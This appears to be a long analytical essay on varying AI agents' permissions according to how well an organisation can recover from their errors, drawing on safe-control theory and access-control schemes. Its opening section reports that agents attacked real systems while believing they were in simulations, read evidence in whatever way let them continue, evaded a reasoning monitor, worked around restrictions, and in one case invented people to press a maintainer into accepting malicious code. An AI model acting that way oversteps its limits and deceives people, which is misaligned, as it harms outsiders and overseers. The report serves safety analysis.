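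Anyone grading the tools in these exercises beforehand would have had good reason to choose R0 or R1 for nearly all of them, since nothing inside a sealed simulation affects anyone outside. Those grades would all have been wrong because one statement about the network was false. This may not have been a one-off error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a wider check of its recent internal tests found various faults in how staff had set up the isolated environments, and that models had used them, though none led to a break-in outside.

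Anthropic first explained that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three more closely, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs that model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding history. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because it would have accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. An agent in the middle of a task therefore seems to be a poor judge of its own environment, as does any monitor that relies on the agent's account.

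The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different kind of error in July 2026. Its staff had deliberately connected their test machines to the internet so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents attempted one security exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

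AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement soon enough as models improved. Its description of the environment was accurate, but its estimate of what an agent might do there was out of date. Staff shut everything down within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody was watching the exercise as it ran, and the alert came from general monitoring of network traffic. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, which it credits largely to attentive human reviewers. These reviewers were strangers to AISI, which had no way of knowing beforehand how much they would catch.

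Errors that reach outsiders are often minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and describes their impact as minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide that mentioned seeing someone who matched the description. Once an officer has read the tip, the action cannot be undone, so it belongs in R4 alongside the destruction of a database. R4 covers a huge range of harm, and a company that set limits by reversibility alone would treat both actions alike.

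### What can be measured now

These people were wrong about things that, in some cases, they could have checked. None of them faced falsified readings or an attacker who exploits the rollback.

The buffer is the easiest part of absorptive capacity to check. Software can determine in seconds whether last night's backup exists, how old it is and whether it is empty. Checking for an empty backup would have exposed GitLab's failure. Only a trial restoration shows that the copy loads and is complete, and it takes longer, so its result is always somewhat out of date. An administrator can check once whether the agent's commands can reach the copy, and again whenever permissions or storage change.

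A company can measure repair time with a drill, but a drill on an unused copy of the database will underestimate it. Nobody has entered new orders in the copy since the simulated mistake, so the repair has no later work to protect. The company could instead let staff keep changing the data for a day after the simulated mistake before starting the repair. Some records will probably need a person's decision.

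A company can also partly test who can make a repair, for example by having the agent's account delete a dummy record and write it back. If the repair depends on a supplier, the company can usually get no more than a contract or a promise, and the PocketOS case showed that even the supplier may at first misjudge what it can recover.

Detection delay is much harder to judge, because a company can time only the errors it eventually finds. At the end of July 2026, the longest delay Anthropic knew of in its security exercises was about three months. In August it found the January incident, and the figure rose to about seven months. A company could plant errors and time how long staff take to notice them, but this would mainly test the staff's own checks. If it deleted the records of invented customers, for example, no customers would complain, and complaints may be how it discovers most of its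 real mistakes.

A company has to rely almost entirely on declaration, rather than measurement, for what outsiders have seen or done. A simple connection test can show whether an agent's machine reaches the internet, and it might have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. A result of no connection is a measurement the company can use, but if the machine is connected, the company can't measure who has read a message, copied a file or acted on a false notice. For an agent that writes to customers, the company can only declare how much of that kind of error it could take back, and the cautious figure is zero.

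## The argument for limits that vary, premise by premise

Even if a company can measure much of its environment's capacity to absorb errors, it doesn't follow that an agent's authority should change from one day to the next. The case for changing it rests on five premises:

1. The harm an error does depends on the state of the environment.
2. That state changes while the agent is in use.
3. A fixed limit must therefore suit the worst state and waste capacity most of the time, or suit a typical state and be unsafe some of the time.
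4. People or software can read the state accurately enough, and soon enough, to adjust the limit.
5. The gain from adjusting the limit exceeds the cost of the errors and attacks that adjusting it makes possible.

Few people would dispute that an agent's surroundings matter or that they change, but both claims cover less than they appear to. The argument is weaker where it relies on readings of those surroundings, and its conclusion depends heavily on how much the company stands to gain.

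### Harm that depends on the environment

One premise is that the harm an error does depends on the state of the environment. Mistakenly deleted data, for example, can be restored if a good copy exists but is otherwise lost permanently. The premise doesn't hold for harms that the environment can never absorb, such as the disclosure of a medical history. The argument has to exclude actions that risk these harms, because a limit calculated from a capacity that is always zero would never vary.

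A company could easily make the mistake of giving its agent one overall level of authority that rises whenever the backups are healthy. The higher level might let the agent delete more records and also email them to an outside auditor without asking. Healthy backups are a reason to allow more deletions, but not to allow the emails. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that reversibility should be the main measure of an action's risk, because it determines whether a failed action has any remedy. On that view, each kind of action needs its own limit.

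Another objection is that buffers exist for outside shocks, and the company shouldn't spend them on its agent. It keeps backups and repair staff in case a disk fails or an intruder wrecks a table. If the agent's mistakes already take up all the room for 100 restorations, a disk failure that afternoon will find none left. The company can answer this by holding back a reserve of R restorations, which changes the formula for a safe deletion rate to

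r ≤ (C − R) / (p·d)

where C is the number of records the company can restore, p the chance that a deletion is wrong and d the detection delay in hours. With a reserve of five, the limit on a healthy weekday falls only from 5,000 an hour to 4,750, but on a weekend with failed backups it falls by half, from 125 to 62.5. With a reserve of ten, the agent must stop altogether whenever the backups fail. So the objection is a good reason to lower every limit, but it also widens the gap between the best and worst conditions, which strengthens the case for letting the limit vary.

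Conditions clearly do change. Shajari lists ways an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same, such as a dependency that degrades or a security control that fails. But a company could keep the environment steady instead of adjusting the agent's permissions. If it kept a second, independent backup and staffed its weekends like its weekdays, it could set a constant limit of 5,000. Where that is cheap, it is probably the better choice, since an extra backup also protects against disk failures and intruders. But weekend staff are expensive, and GitLab's backups did not stay constant even though it intended them to.

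### The cost of a fixed limit

The safe fixed limit for the company's agent is 125 deletions an hour, because that is all the company can absorb on a weekend when backups have failed. On a healthy weekday, a varying limit would allow 5,000 an hour, so the agent could clear 30,000 obsolete records in six hours instead of ten days of round-the-clock work. Power companies also leave capacity unused when they use static line ratings, which cap the current on a line based on cautious assumptions about the weather. If the company fixed the limit at 5,000 instead, the limit would match what it can absorb on a healthy weekday but exceed it in all other conditions.

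Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, calls these errors under-delegation, where people do repetitive work that an agent could safely do, and over-delegation, where an agent takes on work that is hard to verify or could cause widespread damage. A fixed limit leads to one error or the other whenever it doesn't suit the conditions.

However, unused capacity is wasted only if there is work for it to do. If the company accumulates 500 obsolete records a day, its agent can clear them in four hours at the lowest limit, so a higher limit would gain almost nothing. Faster agents may also just shift the delay to a later step. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Bhati's explanation is that review, testing and integration did not speed up to match.

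Fixed limits are also easier to audit and predict. An auditor can check "never more than 125 an hour" from the deletion log alone. To check a varying limit, she also needs a record of each reading at the time and some evidence that it was accurate. The staff who handle complaints would have trouble planning for Thursday without knowing whether the agent would delete 1,000 records that day or 40,000.

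Part of the answer is that a limit can vary and still be simple. The company could allow 500 deletions an hour on weekdays and 125 at weekends, with both limits assuming that the backups have failed. This rule would fit on a card and depends only on the calendar, which staff are unlikely to misread. It accounts for the fourfold difference that comes from staffing. Adjusting for the remaining tenfold difference, which depends on the backups, requires a monitor and an auditor who trusts it.

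Fighter pilots have accepted a varying safeguard on similar terms. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 jets takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying. The F-16 version always recovers the same way, by rolling to level wings and then pulling up, and this familiarity helped pilots trust it. They were much less tolerant of false alarms, and one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Office staff might likewise override a limit that tightened for no reason they could see, though they have less at stake than a pilot close to the ground.

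### Reading the state soon enough

Even an accurate reading can be out of date by the time an agent acts. Wang and colleagues point out that a check goes stale unless it is tied to the exact version of the resource it examined. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a contract for high-risk agents that covers people as well as data. It names the responsible reviewer, records the length of the queue and the reviewer's workload, and lapses if any of these change before the agent acts. For example, an agent preparing a medication order would first have to refresh an outdated medication list, then pass the order to a qualified clinician who could respond within the stated time. Nobody has yet put this specification into operation, but it would check staffing at the time of the action, which a backup monitor alone would not do.

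How quickly an error must be dealt with depends on the system. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives timescales of milliseconds for a robot's motors, seconds for dispatching power and possibly hours for recovering a large computing job. For the company with the obsolete records, even an immediate response would be too late.

Suppose the company's backup storage breaks down at noon on a weekday, cutting the company's capacity from 100 records to 10. A monitor reports this instantly and the agent stops. But the agent has been deleting 5,000 records an hour, so about 100 of its errors are still undiscovered, and stopping it doesn't restore those records. To have only ten undiscovered errors at noon, the agent would have had to slow to 500 deletions an hour by ten o'clock. In general, the company needs warning of a drop in capacity at least one detection delay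 ahead, which is two hours on a weekday and eight on a weekend.

It will often have that much warning, because administrators book their holidays and suppliers announce maintenance. When a nightly backup fails to run, the previous night's copy usually still exists, so capacity declines gradually as that copy ages. But a sudden loss gives no warning, and the only protection against it is never to have more undiscovered errors than the company could handle in the worst state. That means 500 deletions an hour on weekdays and 125 at weekends, the same limits as under the calendar rule.

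### When the gain outweighs the risk

The company can work out when the bet is worth taking. Suppose it raises the limit from 125 to 5,000 for a day because a reading shows healthy backups. If the reading is true, the company gains V. There is a probability q that the reading is false, in which case it loses L instead. The expected result is (1 − q)·V − q·L. When q is small, 1 − q is close to 1, so the higher limit pays if

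V > q·L

In words, the value gained must exceed the chance of a false reading times the resulting loss.

To estimate L, suppose the backups have silently failed. At 5,000 deletions an hour, there are about 100 undiscovered errors and only 10 can be restored, so about 90 customers' records are permanently lost. At 125 an hour, there would be 2.5 undiscovered errors, which staff could repair from invoices and old emails. If each lost record costs the company $500, L is $45,000.

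The gain is smaller than it looks, because a faster agent also makes more errors on good days. If restoring one record takes ten minutes of work at $30 an hour, each error costs $5. One deletion in a hundred is wrong, so repairs cost an average of 5 cents per deletion. If each deletion saves the company 7 cents, the net gain is 2 cents, or $780 for an extra 39,000 deletions over an eight-hour day. If each saved only 4 cents, the agent would lose money at any speed. The extra repairs would also occupy about eight people all day. Bhati's formula for choosing how much autonomy to grant takes the expected value of the work and subtracts the money spent, the expected losses from failure, and the human attention required, each with a weight that the organisation sets.

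With these figures, the break-even value of q is about 1.7%, meaning that roughly one "healthy" reading in 60 is false. If the backups fail on one day in 50 and nobody checks them, q is 2% and the higher limit loses money on average. A check that catches nine failures out of ten lowers q to about 0.2%. The expected loss is then around $90 a day against a gain of $780, so the higher limit pays off. But if a lost record costs $5,000, the expected loss rises to about $920 a day, which exceeds the gain even with that check.

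The calculation leaves out days on which the monitor correctly reports that the backups are healthy but the agent gets every deletion wrong. A better monitor wouldn't help on those days. At 5,000 deletions an hour, the agent makes 10,000 wrong deletions in the two hours before anyone notices, compared with 250 at 125 an hour. Suppose the company restores all the records, and each one beyond the first 100 costs $50 in delay and apologies. The higher limit still adds $487,500 to the damage. Since it gains $780 a day, it is worthwhile only if this happens less than once in 625 days.

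An average also doesn't apply when somebody falsifies the reading on purpose. An attacker who can make failed backups look healthy will wait for a day when the backups have failed, and q is 1 on that day.

Safeguards may also change people's behaviour. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the best-known example, Peltzman's 1975 finding that seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the benefit. Wilde later proposed that people keep to a target level of risk and cancel out any added safety by taking more chances. Bhatia and Neuman suspect something similar will happen with agents. If automatic recovery becomes easy and reliable, they warn, developers will have less reason to check carefully that an action matches what the user wanted. They have no measurements to support this hypothesis. In other fields, such effects have usually been smaller than the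 benefit of the safeguard.

A condition-based limit, however, makes the same trade by design. When the company improves its backups, the formula lets the agent work faster but leaves the company no safer. With a fixed limit of 125, the same improvement would let the company absorb 100 errors on a weekday, when it expects 2.5 errors. A company that wants some added speed and some added safety could raise the limit by less than its capacity to absorb errors grows.

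Things would be worse still if developers relaxed their checks, as Bhatia and Neuman worry they might, because p would rise as well. If the error rate doubled to 2%, an agent running at 5,000 an hour would have 200 undiscovered errors when there is room for only 100. The company would know to lower the limit only if it measured the error rate again. Careless checks would also let through more disclosures and other harms that no backup can repair, so the company has reason to keep its initial checks equally strict however good its recovery is.

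Tightening a limit can also cause losses. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents. An agent that loses authority halfway through a job can leave its user in the same position, so the company should subtract such losses from V.

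### The formal version in safe control

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft and robots use a stricter rule, which allows an action only if a trusted fallback could still return the system to safety afterwards. The rule does not require an estimate of how often the main controller errs.

The underlying mathematics is viability theory, which *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits to Aubin and applies to harvests from ecosystems. It separates states that are acceptable now from states that can stay acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable forever. For a car at distance s from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, it contains the states in which

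v² ≤ 2·b·s

At 8 metres from the wall, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. If the brakes lose half their force, the safe speed falls to about 2.8 metres per second. The speed limit therefore depends on how well the brakes work, just as the company's deletion limit depends on how well its means of recovery works. The undiscovered errors at noon are like the car's speed, because the agent can stop making new errors but can't instantly remove those it has already made.

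The Simplex architecture turns this into a procedure. The main controller, which nobody has been able to verify, proposes an action, and a monitor predicts the resulting state. If the fallback could keep the system safe starting from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, whatever the main controller proposes. Auto GCAS works similarly, with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

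The set of states a system can recover from can change over time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does most of the analysis of a robot's fallback in advance, then assembles the safe region for current conditions while the robot is moving. As with the deletion figures, errors in both directions matter. Overestimating the region is unsafe, and underestimating it makes the fallback take over too early, which wastes performance. In tests on a path-following robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and the system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

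If the company applied this rule to its records, it would have to assume that any deletion too recent to have drawn a complaint might be wrong. It could then allow only as many recent deletions as it could restore, so r·d ≤ C. The limits would be the same as for an agent that is wrong every time, from 50 deletions an hour on a healthy weekday down to 1.25 on a weekend with failed backups. They would protect the company even if the agent misread every record, but the highest is still lower than the 125 an hour that the company could allow on the worst day if it trusted its estimate of the error rate.

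Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, relax the guarantee by stating it as a probability. They study machines that must explore unfamiliar surroundings, and call a plan δ-safe if the machine could return to its starting state with probability at least δ when someone recalls it. They show that safety must be judged for whole plans rather than single states or actions, since a step that is harmless once, like one of the company's deletions, may be disastrous if repeated.

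Moldovan and Abbeel also show that the machine must have one return plan that works often enough across all the environments it might be in. Knowing that some way back exists isn't enough. Suppose the company knew that one of its two backups was good but not which, and that loading the bad one would overwrite the good one. It would have a way back but couldn't safely use it. Deciding whether any δ-safe plan exists generally takes too much computation for large problems, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that is fast but rejects some safe plans.

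One test of a safety rule used a simulated Mars rover that could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter a crater and never leave. Without the rule, the rover soon got stuck. When the rule required a 98% chance of return, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did without the rule, and at 70% it learned about eleven times as much. A rule based on the average of the possible terrains did as badly as no rule. A company that plans for its average capacity could make the same mistake.

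All these methods depend on a model of the environment. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the model, and that predictions become less reliable the longer a recovery takes. Engineers can measure an aircraft's climb rate and add a margin, but the company's model consists of claims about storage, staff and suppliers, and its recoveries take hours. The computation can also go wrong, even for physical systems. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that standard methods, which divide the possible states into a grid, may label unsafe states as safe.

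The fallback must also work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is safe only if its safety controller and decision module run correctly. GitLab's backups did not meet that condition. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to use a fallback without proving it safe in advance, by checking its proposed commands while the system runs. The company could do something similar by loading part of last night's copy each morning before raising the limit.

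Finally, most of these methods assume that the system starts in a safe state. *SiLR* (2026), which deals with agents that run infrastructure such as power networks, points out that these systems sometimes start outside their limits and need several actions to recover. A gate that approves only actions with a safe result would then block every step of the repair except the last. After its storage fails at noon, the company has 100 undiscovered errors and room for 10. A new backup won't fix that by itself, but the gate must still let it run.

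## Proposals for graduated and adaptive permission

A fighter jet's recovery system takes over without anyone's permission, but in an office somebody has to decide who or what may change an agent's limits, and on what evidence. Security researchers studied this question in the early 2000s for people's access to secret documents, and many proposals for AI agents resemble their work. Almost all of these schemes allow permissions to change, but very few make them depend on whether anyone could repair an error.

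### Weighing need against risk

In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the US government protects classified information. A person could normally see a document only with a high enough clearance and a need to know its contents. The panel found that military personnel often bypassed these rules because the rules were unworkable, especially on a battlefield (Washington Times, 2004). People gave documents too low a classification so that they could carry them between meetings. Imagery from Predator drones was unclassified, and troops protected it with improvised practices.

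If a fixed limit is too strict for the work, people may go around it, which leaves them with no limit at all. A calculation of wasted capacity leaves out this drawback.

The JASON panel wanted to judge each use of a document by its chance of leading to a leak. Reading a page once on a secure screen, for example, is less risky than taking a paper copy away. The panel suggested measuring this risk in tokens that people could trade. One token would cover the risk of letting the average person with a Secret clearance see one document for one day, in electronic form only. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, point out that the panel gave no method for calculating how many tokens any other kind of access should require.

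Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, define the risk of a request as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. Their system allows any request below a "soft" boundary and refuses any above a "hard" one. It also allows requests between the two, but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and deducts the excess over the soft boundary from the user's line of risk credit. If the boundaries are 10 and 50, a request with a risk of 30 uses 20 units of credit, so a user with 100 units can make five such requests. Managers periodically compare what each user achieved with the risk the user took, and adjust the user's credit.

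Cheng and colleagues built a prototype for an IBM data-analysis system. They acknowledge that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access rule rests on a guess and that theirs makes it explicit. They state that an organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of its credit lines. This can't be right for requests below the soft boundary, because those use no credit. A person might make a few dozen such requests in a day, but an agent that made 10,000, each with a risk of 9, would add 90,000 units of risk without using any.

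The concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* gives more weight to the reasons for granting access. For each request, software estimates the risk from the person, the equipment and the surroundings, and compares it with the level that the policy accepts. If the risk is acceptable, the person may still have to show a need for the information. If the risk is too high, the policy may still allow access when the need is strong enough. For example, troops under heavy fire might get information no matter how likely it is to leak. Policymakers write the rules and software applies them, though a supervisor may have to vouch for the need. The paper describes a concept that nobody had yet built, with full implementation expected no earlier than 2016. The unsolved problems included how to calculate risk consistently and almost instantly.

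RAdAC takes into account outside conditions such as terrorist threat levels and attacks on the network, and a greater threat can either tighten or loosen access. In *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati give a sample policy that uses two US military alert scales, on both of which 1 is the most severe level. The policy lets a user read a classified document only if the alert level for war is 3 or more severe and the alert level for attacks on networks is 3 or less severe.

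The need for an agent's help can also rise while the capacity to absorb its errors falls. Suppose a billing failure causes a surge of complaints at the company that deletes obsolete records. The agent's help is now worth more, but the staff who would repair its mistakes are busy. A rule based on need would give the agent more authority, while a rule based on capacity would give it less. The company may reasonably accept a larger expected loss because the work is urgent, but the urgency doesn't reduce that loss.

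These schemes reasonably omit recovery, because nobody can take back a leaked secret. NIST's definition of *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* lists the strength of a user's login, the security of the connection and the user's location as evidence of risk, all of which bear on whether a leak will happen. An agent that deletes records or issues refunds can make repairable mistakes, so a scheme for limiting it also needs evidence about repair.

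### Withdrawing permission during use

Older access controls check a request once and then let the access continue. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed usage control, or UCON, in which checks can continue for as long as the access lasts. UCON checks authorisations, which concern the user and the resource; obligations, which are things the user must do; and conditions, which concern the surroundings, such as the time of day, the load on the system or whether it is under attack. If a condition fails during use, the system can end the access at once. Using a resource can also change a recorded attribute, such as a prepaid balance.

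The company could express most of its deletion rules in this form. An authorisation would allow the agent to delete from one table, and an attribute would record how many deletions the agent has left that hour. An obligation would require the agent to save a copy of each record before deleting it. A condition would require last night's backup to exist, and the agent would lose its permission as soon as the backup disappeared.

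UCON is therefore a close precursor of a limit based on recoverability, but an imperfect fit. Its tests return only true or false, so the company would need one rule that always allows 500 deletions an hour on weekdays and another that allows 5,000 while the backup condition holds. Park and Sandhu also treat conditions as outside a user's direct control. That is less true of the staff available for repairs than of a failed disk, because each of the agent's mistakes takes up some of their time. The company would have to record the repair backlog as an attribute that the agent's work changes.

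The model also depends on accurate, current readings. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that this requires a trusted source but leave it to implementation, which is where GitLab's problem lay entirely. Kandala and colleagues go a little further by rating how far to trust each reading and letting an authorised person override the system's decision, but they don't propose a way to calculate the risk itself. Shajari's scheme for AI agents also rechecks authority during use.

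### Levels and reputations

The Knight Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The essay illustrates them with an agent that helps with a research report and whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same at every level. At the first level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests searches. At the second, they divide the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time. At the third, the agent plans and does the work and asks for advice. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over. At the fourth, the user mainly approves what the agent does, and at the fifth, the user only watches.

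The levels don't include a rule for when an agent should move between them. The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers how an agent behaves. A certificate could help a company choose an agent, but it couldn't reflect the current state of that company's backups.

Suppose the company used the levels and moved its agent from the observer to the approver level whenever the backups failed. If checking a deletion takes 30 seconds, 125 deletions an hour would need slightly more than one person working full time. At the weekday limit of 500, the checks would occupy more than four people, who might otherwise be rebuilding records from invoices. Lowering an agent's autonomy uses up staff time, which is part of the environment's capacity to absorb errors. Lowering its authority, by allowing fewer deletions, doesn't have this drawback.

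*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a system of changing permissions for agents that hand work to one another. An agent would have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse and has little at stake, provided that the agent belongs to an approved organisation, holds a current safety certificate or has a good enough reputation. In fields such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task required it and for as long as the task lasted, in some cases after a person had approved. An agent that passed on part of its task could pass on only the permissions that part needed.

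In this scheme, an agent's authority grows with its reputation. An agent with a poor record faces compulsory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a good record works with little intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system cancels its credentials and those of any agents it has delegated to. An agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular skills. An agent that had deleted only scratch copies for a year would then have no credential for working on live customer data.

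In this scheme, the environment mostly affects who does the work. If an outside service fails or computing costs jump, the delegating agent reconsiders its plan and may give the task to another agent. When a reversible subtask fails, the delegating agent can reassign it automatically, but when an irreversible and critical one fails, it must stop or call in a person. The framework treats reversibility as a characteristic of the task and counts deleting a database as irreversible. That is cautious, but it means that a working backup would never give the agent broader permissions. A failed backup wouldn't cancel the agent's credentials either, since the triggers for cancellation concern the agent's reputation and behaviour.

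Tomašev and colleagues present no experiments, but they anticipate a practical problem with any limit that moves. A task may pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents, so they suggest waiting periods to prevent this. The company might need something similar if its backup monitor kept switching between "healthy" and "failed" and changed the deletion limit each time.

### Budgets for failure and attention

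Google's reliability engineers have long restricted new releases when a service fails too often. The people responsible for the service agree on a target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed over four weeks. The other 0.1% is the error budget. If the service receives 10 million requests, 10,000 may fail. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new versions. Once it is used up, they release only urgent fixes until the service meets its target again. Because developers and operators accept the number beforehand, they no longer have to argue over each release.

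The budget counts failures whatever their cause, so a network fault can use it up and halt releases even though no release was to blame. The limit therefore responds to the state of the environment, but only to harm that has already happened. It doesn't measure what staff could repair next. A service whose backups have been failing silently for a month may still have its entire budget. Unnoticed errors don't count against the budget either. If the company's agent deletes the records of customers who pay once a year, some of those errors may not show up until the customers try to renew.

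Bhati extends the idea to coding agents with an "agentic autonomy budget". Each task draws on three limited resources: money, tolerance for risk, and human attention. The risk budget covers how reversible a failure would be, how far the damage could spread, and how much of an existing error budget it would use. The attention budget covers the time people spend answering an agent's questions, reviewing its work and responding when something breaks. An agent may have as much autonomy as all three budgets allow. Software that Bhati calls a control plane would assess each task, choose the agent's tools and spending limit, and stop the work when further progress no longer justified the cost.

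This proposal comes closest to measuring absorptive capacity in its treatment of human attention, and some evidence suggests that attention is scarce. Bhati cites Google's figure that the author of an average code change actively works on it for about 60 minutes between sending it for review and submitting it. An agent that proposed 50 such changes in a day would create about 50 hours of work for somebody. Nobody knows in general how many agents one person can supervise, and Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out.

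But Bhati's formula for choosing a plan doesn't fully enforce the attention budget. It subtracts the human time a plan needs, multiplied by a weight, and applies strict constraints only to security, policy and service targets. Suppose a plan is worth $1,000 and needs three hours of review, and the company values an hour at $60. Ignoring other costs, the plan scores $820 and looks attractive even if the only reviewer has just one hour available. The company would have to add the available hours as a strict constraint, or raise the weight whenever staff are short. Bhati presents the budget as a construct for others to validate and reports no experiments on it.

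### Envelopes that narrow with severity

Organisations often approve a rule once instead of approving every action taken under it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that such rules allow. Their example is an agent that rebooks business trips. For a domestic flight in the same cabin, with a fare increase below a set cap, the agent may hold a seat and draft a message to the traveller. If the increase is close to the cap, it must ask. It may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

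An action lies inside the envelope if it passes four tests. It must be what the user asked for, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and fall within the agent's authority. Software often can't be certain about these, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version based on probability, in which an action a is allowed if

Pr(a passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required at that severity. The required confidence never falls as severity rises. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the action passes each of the four tests, and its uncertainties about them are independent. Its confidence that the action passes all four is then 0.98⁴, or about 92%. That would be enough to draft a message if drafting required 90% confidence, but not to delete a live record if deletion required 99%.

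Some of the tests check the state of the environment. In the travel example, the list of available flights must be less than 15 minutes old, and the method must include a way to release the seat. Severity could also depend on the environment, although Armesto and Kolb don't develop this. The company could give a deletion a low severity score when it has a working backup and a high one when it doesn't, so the envelope would shrink on mornings after a failed backup. Greater confidence wouldn't protect the company from every mistake, because an agent that has misread the column with the last payment date may be very sure about each of its wrong deletions.

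Armesto and Kolb prove that if someone makes any of the four tests stricter, loosens none and changes nothing else, every action in the new envelope was already in the old one. An auditor could therefore confirm that an emergency tightening hadn't permitted anything new. The proof doesn't cover a revision that adds a tool or splits an action into smaller parts. They also show that approving each step isn't enough to approve a sequence, which needs its own rules about order and cumulative risk. The company could use these rules to account for its restoration capacity, by capping recent deletions as a group even when each one is allowed. The paper is conceptual, and it presents its claims about performance as hypotheses and suggests how to test them.

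The proposals differ most in who may change a limit and in what, if anything, they measure about recovery.

| Scheme | What moves the limit | Who or what moves it | What it measures about recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk credit | The request's risk and the user's results | Managers set the credit and software charges it | Nothing |
| RAdAC | Risk, need and outside threats | Software, under policymakers' rules | Nothing |
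| UCON | Attributes, obligations and conditions | Software, under rules whose author the model leaves open | Any condition someone writes in |
| Autonomy levels | A design decision | The developer | Nothing |
| Intelligent AI Delegation | The task's stakes and the agent's reputation | The delegator and automatic cut-offs | Reversibility, as a trait of the task |
| Error budget | Failures so far | Monitoring software, under an agreed target | Nothing directly |
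| Autonomy budget | Value, cost, risk and attention | Software, with weights the organisation sets | Reversibility and staff time |
| Delegation envelope | Confidence and severity | Software, under rules the institution approves | Whether the method includes a way back |

### What deployed agents do

The permission modes in coding agents are simpler than any of these schemes. OpenAI's Codex, like Claude Code, has one setting for what the agent's commands can touch and another for when it must ask for approval. In both, a person picks the mode, and it stays the same even if a backup fails. Claude Code's check for uncommitted work is a small exception, since it detects some of what a mistake would destroy.

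Users grant agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. This is graduated autonomy based on the agent's track record, as judged by the user. The figures don't show whether experienced users had better backups or had simply grown used to the agent, and familiarity alone would give them no more protection from a rare, large mistake.

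The same study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API were irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements from records of the actions. It could recognise an email to a customer as irreversible, but it could not check whether a deleted file had a copy elsewhere.

Government advice also concentrates on limits that an organisation sets beforehand. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to assess an agent's risks at the start and restrict its tools, data and autonomy accordingly. It treats reversibility as one factor in that assessment. It also recommends monitoring agents in use and requiring human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. An organisation could follow this advice without checking its backups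 again after the initial assessment.

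## Recomputing an agent's authority while it works

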